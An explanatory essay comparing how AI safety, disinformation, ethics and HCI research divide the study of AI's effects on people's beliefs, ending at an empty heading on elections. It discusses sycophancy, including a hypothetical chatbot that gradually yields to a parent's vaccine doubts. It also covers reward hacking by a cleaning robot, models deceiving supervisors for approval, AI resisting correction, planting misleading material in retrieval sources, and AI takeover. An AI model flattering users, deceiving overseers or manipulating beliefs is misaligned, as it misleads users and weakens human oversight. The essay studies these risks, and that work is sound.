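# Who Studies AI's Effects on What People Believe: The Division of Labor Between AI Safety, Disinformation, Ethics and Human-Computer Interaction Research

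## Which research fields study what AI does to people's beliefs?

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's or a society's ability to form true and well-supported beliefs. An AI system can cause it by confidently stating something false, by agreeing with a user who is wrong, or by being so convenient that people stop checking what they used to check. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that this harm matters more as language models take over work that people once did with search engines, reference books and experts. They cite an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

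Technical AI safety, disinformation studies, AI ethics and human-computer interaction (HCI) each study part of how AI affects people's beliefs. Technical AI safety has mostly left epistemic harms off its research agendas. Did safety researchers leave these harms out because researchers in the other three fields were already working on them? Has this division of labor been efficient, or has it left some harms of capable AI systems that no field is in a position to measure and fix? Capable systems here are those that converse, search, reason and act for a user at or above the level of a skilled human.

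### Harm to a user, a group and a society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes the interests of an individual, a collective and society at large. In epistemic harm, the interest set back is being able to find out what is true.

A tenant might ask a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit, in words that make the hoped-for answer obvious, and the chatbot might confirm the tenant's mistaken reading of the lease. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Harm doesn't require a false belief, though. Marchal and colleagues also worry about cognitive deskilling, where people who hand their reasoning to an assistant get worse at reasoning. They may hold mostly true beliefs and still be unable to notice when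 the assistant is wrong.

Suppose the five members of a hospital's drug committee each consult the same assistant before they meet, and it makes the same mistake each time. The members then take their agreement as confirmation. A committee meets partly so that its members can catch each other's errors, and here that check has failed without anyone being especially careless. Smuha counts collective harm as the sum of what the members suffer, which is a bit too narrow for this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) fits better because it treats bodies such as courts and scientific panels as having their own beliefs, which can be well or badly supported.

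As an example of societal harm, Marchal and colleagues describe an AI agent asked for a report on market sentiment. The agent picks up a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems take in the report and spread it further. A reader who tries to check the story then finds several reports that agree because they all come from the same fictional story. This reader may never have used a chatbot. Smuha thinks societal harm is distinct because it reaches people who had no dealings with the system.

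The last two examples involve harm to collective epistemics, which is how well a group or society finds out, checks and shares what is true. Philosophers study it by comparing institutions. One question in the Stanford entry is how often a given trial system reaches accurate judgments, and whether another system would do better. The individual and collective levels also depend on each other. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that individuals get part of the justification for their beliefs from collective standards. A patient who trusts a printed dosage relies on a profession's habit of checking, so if that habit weakens, the patient has less reason to believe the dosage is right.

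### How the four fields began

HCI research has the oldest institutions of the four fields. According to ACM SIGCHI's *CHI Conference History*, about 900 people met at the National Bureau of Standards in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in March 1982 for a conference on human factors in computer systems, and the first meeting called CHI was in Boston in December 1983. CHI is still the field's main venue, and ACM SIGCHI, the professional group that runs it, says it is generally considered the most prestigious.

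The part of this work that matters most for beliefs came from studies of automation in settings such as aircraft cockpits. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed these studies and sorted the ways people go wrong with automated systems into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, where operators stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. With AI, overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgment would have been better. False alarms commonly cause disuse, the opposite failure, in which operators rely on automation too little. Designers often forget how rare the dangerous event is. If the event occurs once in a thousand checks, an alarm that catches 99% of real events and misfires on 1% of normal ones will be false about ten times out of eleven, and operators will learn to ignore it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate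 a task without regard for how the people around it will then perform.

HCI researchers still see the problem roughly that way. They study how people interact with a system, using controlled experiments, usage logs and interviews. They typically measure how people's actions or beliefs differ when the system changes.

Technical AI safety began with philosophical worries about machines more capable than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how such machines might escape human control. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned these worries into five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. It became the first widely used technical agenda, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding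 and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits it with setting the field's early direction.

AI safety researchers study the model itself. They test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), try to interpret their internal computations, and retrain them to remove unwanted behavior. Some methods aim to help a human overseer judge well. In debate, for example, two AI systems, often copies of the same one, argue over an answer, and a less capable supervisor decides which side made the stronger case. The results are usually measured changes in behavior or demonstrations that a model can do something its developers don't want it to be able to do.

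When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled a collection of AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to the subject. They added work from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing set of peer-reviewed papers. Safety papers also appear at large general machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML.

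Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on misinformation, and they complain that people in the field often treat such topics as marginal. "Technical AI safety" is a narrower term for research on making AI systems behave as intended and on preventing severe harm from them, mostly by changing or testing the model.

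The US presidential election came five months after the 2016 agenda and brought a surge of research on false and manipulative content. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, searched the Scopus database for papers with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other metadata. They found 118 from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. Those numbers overstate the size of the field. When the researchers linked papers by shared authors, 6,797 of the 13,339 ended up in a cluster of one, many because they used the word only in passing, such as a cardiology paper that mentions "misinformation and unrealistic expectations". The pandemic also drove part of the growth. Still, researchers in the field noticed the surge too. Camargo and Simon (2022), in *Mis- and disinformation studies are too big to fail*, write of an "explosion of papers in all directions".

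Research on misinformation predates the surge. Doctors were writing about food misinformation in the 1950s. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others showed that misleading information after an event can alter people's memory of it, so that a witness who saw a stop sign might remember a yield sign. That work mattered in court cases that depended on children's testimony. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that it also influenced today's research more than researchers generally acknowledge.

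Most disinformation researchers since 2016 have studied content and its spread, usually on social media. They measure how often people see and share false claims, build software to detect those claims, and run experiments on whether a correction or an advance warning changes what people believe. They publish in communication, computer science, psychology, political science and economics journals, and in specialist outlets such as the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, where Camargo and Simon published.

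The two main AI ethics research conferences both began in February 2018. One was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then called FAT\* and now FAccT. According to ACM FAccT, it grew out of workshops that had run for more than four years, and its first program at New York University's law school had 17 peer-reviewed papers. Two of the papers won awards: one measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classification, and the other was a case study of risk prediction in a Pennsylvania county's child protection service.

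The other conference was AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, whose organizers invited papers on fairness and transparency, but also on value alignment, human-level AI and "Controlling AI". The program guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists topics from all four fields over two days in New Orleans, a mix that seems odd now. A talk on when an AI system might resist correction came an hour before a session on bias. The next day included a paper on finding news posts that draw high consensus on social media, and one of the student posters was about people trusting robots too much. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both known for their concern with extreme risks.

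Ethics researchers study the people an AI system affects, particularly groups it treats worse than others. They audit systems for unequal error rates, write case studies, interview the people affected, and do legal and philosophical analysis. Their results include documented disparities and arguments about who should answer for them. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and historical inequities that the system reproduces.

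### One parent, one chatbot, six weeks

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A parent reads online that it is safer to spread childhood vaccines over several extra years than to follow the recommended schedule. The evidence doesn't support this, and a chatbot says so when the parent first asks. The parent comes back somewhat irritated, with screenshots and a story about a neighbor's child, and the chatbot disagrees less firmly. Its memory feature stores a note that this user prefers a slower schedule, and later answers build on that note. After six weeks the parent has gone from half convinced to nearly certain, though perhaps none of the chatbot's replies contained a false sentence.

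A technical safety researcher would study the model's replies, testing whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure, after how many turns, and whether the stored note makes the problem worse. This doesn't require the actual parent, because the researcher can script thousands of simulated users who push in different ways and grade every reply against the medical evidence. The tests require access to the model, and a fix requires access to its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers and behaves. The remedy would be a model that stays polite while holding its position, and a test that the developer runs before release.

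An HCI researcher would focus on the parent and ask when they stopped checking the AI's answers. A study could recruit several hundred parents, record their beliefs and confidence before and after some weeks of use, log which sources they open, and give a comparison group ordinary web search. Parasuraman and Riley's review offers some possible reasons why people stop checking. They found that monitoring depends on a person's workload and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Someone who has had months of good answers about recipes and taxes has little reason to start opening the sources on vaccines. The remedies are changes to the interface, such as clearer signs of uncertainty or a prompt to write down a question for the pediatrician before reading on.

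Disinformation researchers would start with the claim itself. They would ask who first spread it, how many people have seen it, and whether the chatbot picked it up from the same pages. Marchal and colleagues note that attackers can plant misleading material in the sources from which AI systems retrieve their answers, so someone may have written those pages with chatbots in mind. The researchers would use archives of posts, a list of what the chatbot retrieved, and repeated surveys of what the public believes about vaccines. Their remedies would include fact-checks, action against coordinated accounts, and "prebunking", which warns people about a misleading claim before they see it. A psychologist in Loftus's tradition might instead ask whether the parent still remembers that the first reply was correct.

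An ethics researcher would ask who the parent is, and whether the replies would have softened as quickly in another language or for a user who mentioned a different background. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) points out that a marginalized group may trust dominant institutions less, which puts its members at a disadvantage when those institutions offer medical advice. Members of such a group have more to lose from a chatbot that goes along with their doubts. To answer these questions, the researcher needs matched conversations that differ only in language or stated background, interviews with parents, and the company's records of what it tested and for whom. The remedies would be published audits, a say for affected communities in how the system handles medical questions, and someone at the company who handles parents' complaints.

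That last remedy runs into what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. People often don't notice that an AI system has harmed them, and have trouble proving it if they do. A parent who is now nearly certain has nothing to complain about, and the child hasn't used the chatbot.

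## Why did technical safety agendas leave epistemic harms out?

The most direct evidence of why technical AI safety left out epistemic harms is in its research agendas. In these papers, researchers list the problems they think the field should work on and mention, usually in a sentence or two, what they are leaving out. No central body decides which problems belong to the field, and a handful of these agendas are the closest substitute.

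### What the agendas include and leave out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess with something opaque. All five of the paper's research problems concern a system that does something its designer didn't want.

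"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions other kinds of harm twice. The introduction expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turns to accidents. Near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", the paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, with a one-line question and citations for each. The question about abuse is how to stop people from using machine learning to attack or harm others, and its only citation is an open letter on autonomous weapons. The paper says a thorough overview of these topics is beyond its scope, but it describes the research as having "both urgency and great promise" and expects useful overlap with the paper's own problems.

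In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues note that researchers in machine learning and other fields have begun to work on the topics the paper leaves out, but they don't give that as their reason for omitting them. Their list of these topics doesn't include misinformation or persuasion.

An earlier passage in the paper may explain why. Amodei and colleagues expected safety to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy. They wrote that systems that only output a recommendation to a person "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike a system that controls an industrial process. On that view, what a person comes to believe after reading an output is unlikely to cause much harm. This was a fair assumption about the speech systems they gave as an example, but it fits badly with the chatbot in the vaccine case, whose only action over six weeks was to send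 text to a parent.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) did include epistemics. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt sorted the field's problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which is about the setting in which people use AI systems. They split systemic safety into cybersecurity and "improved epistemics and decision making". They argued that reliable AI won't be safe if the institutions that steer it make bad decisions, just as misunderstandings during the Cold War brought the world close to disaster several times even though nuclear weapons worked reliably. They proposed AI systems that forecast events and others that raise considerations a decision-maker has missed. They also warned that officials might rely too much on a good forecasting tool.

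*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* aimed to improve the judgment of political leaders and military command centers, not of voters, patients or parents. It also treated AI mainly as a remedy for bad judgment and much less as a cause of it. Epistemics seems to have had a rather weak place in the agenda as well. Hendrycks's preview of the paper, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), covered robustness, monitoring and alignment but skipped systemic safety, the category that included epistemics.

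Both agendas did cover the beliefs of one person, the human who supervises the AI. Amodei and colleagues asked how to train a system well when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that a system trained to win human approval would learn to win it by deception, and wanted methods to catch claims that are convincing but untrue. A chatbot that softens its answer on vaccines because users reward agreement has much the same fault. Safety researchers mostly studied how this fault affects what the supervisor believes about the system, and largely left out how it affects what everyone else believes about the world.

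Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gave more explicit reasons for their boundary. This is Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four sources of risk:

- **Misuse:** the user sets out to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend.
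- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realizing it.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organizations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most of the severe ones. They exclude structural risks because each often needs "a bespoke approach", and because an AI developer is badly placed to create the new norms or institutions these risks tend to require. They also restrict the plan to severe harm, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. They consider other harms important too, but argue that severe harm requires different methods because nobody can wait to observe such an incident before preparing for it.

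Both limits exclude epistemic harms. When one AI agent reports a fictional story about a company's collapse and other systems spread it, that is a structural risk. The vaccine chatbot is probably a case of misalignment, since Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases picked up in training, but the harm from changing one family's vaccine schedule is not nearly severe enough. If the same drift affected ten million families who use one popular model, the total harm could be large. It wouldn't be a structural risk, because retraining that model would prevent it, but it would still fit poorly in a plan about incidents because there would be no single event to detect and respond to.

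The boundary was in roughly the same place in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), based on discussions in May to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, covers technical research and excludes AI policy research, though the official July edition has a section on assessing the downstream impact of AI systems. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* describes the technical research that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, wanted to fund in 2026. Its call for proposals put misalignment in frontier systems first, and its other aims were better measurement and the oversight of systems more capable than people. Yet the projects featured in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include one called "Deception & Misinformation: Elicitation and Testing". Misinformation research can apparently get funded as trustworthy AI research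 when it tests models.

The reasons stated in an agenda may be incomplete. Hendrycks later explained that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. Researchers who tone down one concern for their readers may do the same with others, so it makes sense to compare the stated reasons with what safety researchers went on to study.

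### Had other fields already claimed these harms?

None of these agendas gives another field's work on epistemic harms as its reason for leaving them out. Hendrycks and colleagues come fairly close. They refer to a "large ecosystem" of work on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, which they say they strongly support, and then narrow their own discussion "for purposes of scope". The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, comes closer in its call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It excludes technical work on unequal access to AI agents as "a distinct agenda". It also excludes AI for democratic institutions, because that work aims to help people cooperate with one another rather than to make AI systems safer.

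The best evidence that safety researchers did reason this way comes from a paper that criticizes them for it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that researchers often dismiss a problem because somebody else is already interested in it, and called this a mistake.

The dates, however, don't fit well with the idea that safety researchers left misinformation to other fields. The 2016 agenda came out before the first FAccT and AIES conferences, but fairness researchers were already holding workshops, so Amodei and colleagues could have left fairness to them. There was no large field studying how misinformation spreads online, yet they didn't mention that subject either. By 2021 that field existed, but Hendrycks and colleagues named only policy, privacy, fairness and ethics when they described the work around them. If they had meant to leave misinformation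 to the people studying it, they would probably have mentioned those people.

Computer security is an even better test of whether safety researchers avoided subjects that others had claimed, because it was an established field long before any of these agendas. In 2016 it was on the same list of related problems as fairness and abuse, with six citations, but safety researchers later made it part of their own work. The 2021 agenda puts attacks on models under robustness, its first heading, and gives half of systemic safety to cybersecurity. By 2025, Shah and colleagues were using a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as their example of misuse, and had borrowed a method from security, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider.

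Neglect alone does not explain why safety researchers took up security but not misinformation, because both fields had neglected parts. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity. Most misinformation researchers studied posts on social media, and few could yet have studied how months of conversation with a machine affect a person's beliefs.

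Unlike misinformation, security offered a sudden disaster to prevent, such as the loss of a power grid, and a problem that machine learning researchers already knew how to work on. That problem was adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Other fields' claims to the topic may have made it easier to keep epistemic harms out after 2018, but they don't explain why safety researchers left those harms out in the first place.

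### Did the harms seem less severe?

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) most clearly stated the view that these harms were real but smaller, estimating that the threat from persuasive AI was "maybe 10x smaller" than that from standard alignment failures. She argued that people evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so a short conversation with a stranger shouldn't easily change how they act. She added that political canvassing seemed to have small effects at most, and that only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She also thought that most past alarms about epistemic decline had been wrong, and that this one was likely to be overblown because social media was such a heated topic, so she wanted stronger evidence than usual before treating it as a major problem.

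Barnes worried more about long relationships than short conversations. A spouse probably influences someone's opinions far more than an advertisement does. Until now, persuaders have had limited time for each person, but AI removes that limit. Barnes described an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check. The user comes to trust it on matters they can't check, and eventually lets it filter their news.

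She gave a 30% chance that developers could build such an assistant at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She thought that after that point persuasion would be just one tool of a power-seeking system. She gave a 15% chance to a much stronger kind of persuasion, in which people who know the AI may be lying still have an even chance of coming to trust it above other sources. She called these numbers "very made-up", but the assistant she described is close to what many people now use, and the vaccine case works the same way.

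Others shared Barnes's doubts. In February 2024, the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, released the episode *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that we seriously underrate the judgment of ordinary people.

If safety researchers chose their problems by severity, we would expect them to have included epistemic harms mainly in their most extreme forms. Hendrycks and Mazeika did this when they listed "eroded epistemics" among eight hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently curtails humanity's potential. They were concerned that personalized disinformation and highly persuasive AI could undermine collective decision-making and people's shared sense of reality. The list also includes "enfeeblement", an extreme version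 of deskilling in which people hand so much over to machines that humanity can no longer govern itself. A list like this leaves out milder versions, such as a patient no longer checking what a chatbot says.

So severity explains the omission fairly well, though the low estimates may have been wrong. Barnes's factor of ten applies only to persuasion as a problem separate from alignment. She added that one could just as reasonably say that about a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failures would involve societal-scale persuasion.

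In *What's important in AI for epistemics* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so if it happens, it will probably be because people underestimated the risk. He writes that his estimate of the chance of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 10%. A separate persuasion threat one-tenth as large would add 1 percentage point of risk, whereas good collective epistemics, if they halved the chance of takeover, would lower it by 5 points. No project could give everyone well-calibrated beliefs, but one that got a tenth of the way might lower it by half a point. Finnveden also has to assume that leaders who understood the danger would stop racing each other. He is fairly optimistic that they would, even when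 they lead rival countries, though this optimism seems debatable. Still, if he is even partly right, epistemic harm also makes other threats worse, so ranking it as one threat among many understates it.

### Was there already enough work on misinformation?

Many people in and around AI safety choose problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, which is how little work a problem already receives. Neglectedness matters because an extra researcher usually achieves more where few others are working. 80,000 Hours, for example, argues for work on power-seeking AI partly on the grounds that it is "neglected and tractable". Misinformation already receives constant press coverage and is the subject of thousands of papers, so it looks like a poor choice in terms of neglectedness.

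The 80,000 Hours list of pressing problems is consistent with this reasoning. As of July 2026, its seven core problems and six emerging priorities did not include misinformation. One emerging priority was "AI-enhanced decision making", or using AI to help people think better, which far fewer people work on.

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave twelve safety problems one to three dots on each of the three factors. They recommended that researchers consider the product of the factors, so the last column here multiplies the dots for five of the problems.

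| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Machine learning for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that these are rough guesses, so the exact products shouldn't be given much weight. But improving epistemics scores well above adversarial robustness and above transparency, the study of how models work inside. Safety researchers kept working on both robustness and transparency, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one branch of transparency research, mechanistic interpretability, as increasingly influential. If neglectedness had decided what the field worked on, we would expect researchers to have moved from those two areas to epistemics.

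The table doesn't show how crowded the field thought misinformation was, because "improving epistemics" again meant tools for political leaders. Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to applying neglectedness to a whole research community or to major funders, because they see it as a guide for one researcher deciding what to do next. If a whole community abandons a problem because others are working on it, the problem becomes much more neglected.

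Whether epistemic harms seemed neglected also depended on how broadly one defined them. A safety researcher who looked up "misinformation" in 2023 would have found a crowded field, but very little on how using the same AI assistant for a year affects people's judgment, since no one had used a capable one for much longer than that. The size of the misinformation literature was therefore a bad reason to avoid studying the effects of long-term assistant use.

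### Could developers fix these harms, and could researchers measure them?

Shah and colleagues' reason for excluding structural risks, that a developer can't do much about them, is a good one for some epistemic harms. No lab can decide how newsrooms check AI-written reports or what courts accept as evidence. But this reason should leave developers responsible for any harm that they could prevent by changing their own model. Barnes listed several things that a developer could do about persuasion:

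- Train models to be truthful and well calibrated instead of training them toward a particular set of values.
- Prohibit manipulative uses of its products.
- Avoid training on naive customer feedback, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

None of these requires a new institution. Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave improving epistemics the same tractability score as adversarial robustness, which safety researchers have worked on for years.

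Shah and colleagues also look beyond the model when the harm is a cyberattack. To counter misuse, they propose using AI to strengthen society's defenses, for instance by quickly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. They could have proposed something similar for epistemic harm, such as tools that show readers when five reports all come from one source. Misuse also requires work tailored to each threat, since testing whether a model can help a hacker is little help in judging whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the plan covers cyberattacks but leaves out structural epistemic harms.

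A better explanation may be that epistemic harms are hard to measure. Machine learning researchers make progress largely by agreeing on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, and competing to improve the score. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a good benchmark makes a vague goal concrete and draws many researchers to it. They advise researchers to study small, measurable versions of future problems. Amodei and colleagues likewise chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed good judgment and human autonomy among the values that are hard to define and measure, and warned that AI systems will optimize whatever is measurable instead. Researchers may likewise have favored problems they could measure.

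If measurement was the obstacle, we would expect safety researchers to have studied the epistemic harms they could score from a model's answers and left out those they could detect only by following people over time. This is roughly what happened with honesty, which they can study without recruiting participants.

Persuasion fits this explanation less well. Barnes thought it was unusually easy to measure. She calculated that with $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with an AI for ten minutes and report their opinions afterward, which would yield 30 million conversations. Finnveden points to a test called "web of lies", from a paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities, in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. In late 2025, *From Discovery to Deployment*, an update from the technical safety organization FAR.AI,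 described an experiment with nearly 3,000 participants on whether the truth wins out when language models persuade people, which shows that safety researchers can run large studies with human participants.

But these studies mostly cover brief encounters. Barnes warned that what people say right after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later, or what they act on. It takes even longer to see whether someone's reasoning has gotten worse, and a study of how a hospital committee stops catching its own errors would need many committees. Long-range forecasting has a similar problem. Finnveden notes that for questions more than a year ahead, researchers have no known outcomes to train on and must fall back on human feedback. The benchmark explanation is therefore weak for persuasion but convincing for deskilling and harm to collective epistemics.

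### Did companies have reasons to look away?

Barnes described persuasion and manipulation as a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for application" of AI models. She expected demand from advertisers, who spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and from propagandists, who spend tens of billions. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote more generally in their 2021 agenda that the companies that set the goals of future AI systems may not act purely in the public interest. This is surprising, since the group included researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI. Their examples were firms that told customers cigarettes were healthy and platforms that maximized clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and ended up addicting many users.

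Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about using "safety" to refer only to future catastrophes. A company could then engage in what critics call "safety-washing", talking about its commitment to safety while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

Commercial motives don't seem to explain the omission, because agendas from governments and charities mostly leave out epistemic harms too. *Our priority research areas*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), limits its Alignment Project to risks from misaligned AI systems. Schmidt Sciences also puts misalignment first, and neither organization sells a chatbot. No company is known to have said that it kept epistemic harms off an agenda to protect its profits, though a company would be unlikely to say so. The 2021 agenda, written by people at two companies, did include epistemics. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical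 safety plan excludes structural risks, but the company let its researchers publish on epistemic harm separately. Some of them helped write *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, the 2026 paper on the growing importance of epistemic harm.

Commercial motives could still have had an indirect effect. Four of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and governments and charities may have inherited a boundary that people in companies drew. That would be hard to prove or rule out. Commercial motives seem to explain why companies train products on user approval better than they explain what safety researchers wrote.

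### The case for including epistemic harms

Finnveden had already argued for work on epistemics in January 2024. In *Project ideas*, he proposed organizations that use AI to investigate important questions, tests of whether AI systems are truthful, and laws against using language models for persuasion. He thought some of this was urgent because if people get bad enough at judging sources, they may no longer recognize a better one, and the damage then sustains itself. He also thought people might be able to agree on which methods to trust while nobody yet knows which side AI's answers will favor on many controversial questions. That opportunity might not last, because once the answers are known, people who dislike them will have a reason to reject the methods.

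Yet even Finnveden placed these projects outside the core of AI safety, in a series he described as being for work "not targeted at solving alignment or engineered pandemics". Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he mainly wanted to help people make better decisions about AI. Barnes was more concerned about what AI might do to everyone's beliefs, but thought this danger was much smaller than misalignment. Neither argued that an ordinary user's mistaken beliefs should concern safety researchers as much as a misaligned model.

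Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, including research on misinformation. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. In the 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for example, Amodei and colleagues put fairness and abuse under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" and gave them a line each.

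They defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, it explains what existing safety research has in common, since a philosophical argument about power-seeking and a method for detecting unusual inputs share little apart from the aim of reducing harm. Second, they expect it to prevent more harm. They argue that a field that ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent should do better than one that first discards everything unrelated to a future catastrophe. The two kinds of harm can also have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text.

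Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't. They also conclude that AI labs shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers who study deception by AI should use what others have learned about misinformation.

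The weakest part of their argument is the comparison between fields. They assume, without showing it, that a field with a much wider remit could judge a persuasion experiment against an interpretability project on merit, and carry out both as well as specialists would. Their definition also leaves out part of what a victim of epistemic harm might need. They see accountability mainly as justice for people AI has harmed, and only secondarily as a way to prevent harm. Getting someone at the company to answer the parent's complaint would therefore mostly fall outside AI safety, even under the broadest definition proposed in this debate.

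## What do disinformation and ethics research cover, and where do they stop?

Disinformation researchers usually think of harm as coming from a message that someone produces, a platform distributes, and an audience sees and may believe or pass on. "Misinformation" covers any false or misleading claim, while most researchers reserve "disinformation" for false claims that someone spreads to deceive.

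### How researchers measure the harm

Disinformation research mainly measures exposure (who saw the message), belief (who accepted it) and sharing (who passed it on). A high figure for one doesn't necessarily mean an effect on another, as Russia's operation around the 2016 US election shows. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the peak and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. On Twitter, however, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, but point out that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so it may not have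 failed entirely.

To measure belief, researchers typically show people a message and ask whether they agree with its main claim. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes one such experiment with 8,221 US respondents. The researchers took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran, created AI-generated versions, and compared how persuasive people found them. Such an experiment shows how propaganda affects people who read it, but not whether they would have come across it, which is central to much of the dispute about AI.

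### Does AI change anything besides supply?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They addressed three of these fears: that AI would produce more misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation was already abundant, cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small, very active group consumed most of it, and its members stood out for their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access. If these people can already find what they want, extra misinformation will mostly go unread, because AI doesn't give anyone more time to read.

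On quality, they noted that Photoshop had long let people make convincing fakes, and that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would never see the improved fakes. AI could also improve reliable news. They cited an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content before people read both equally often. The number is so high because misinformation is rare. If people read 50 reliable articles for each misleading one, misleading articles would need to gain 50 times as much appeal to be read as often. But this sets a very high bar for concern, since a false claim about vaccines could do a lot of damage long before people read as much misinformation as news.

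On personalization, they argued that AI can write a tailored message but doesn't make it cheaper to reach its intended reader, and that targeted political advertising has small effects. They added that language models "do not hold direct information about users themselves". That was reasonable in 2023, but it doesn't describe an assistant with a memory feature, like the one in the vaccine case that stored a note about the parent's preferences.

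Simon and colleagues also thought the alarm itself could do harm by lowering people's trust in accurate news. They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media and that the effects might be worse elsewhere.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

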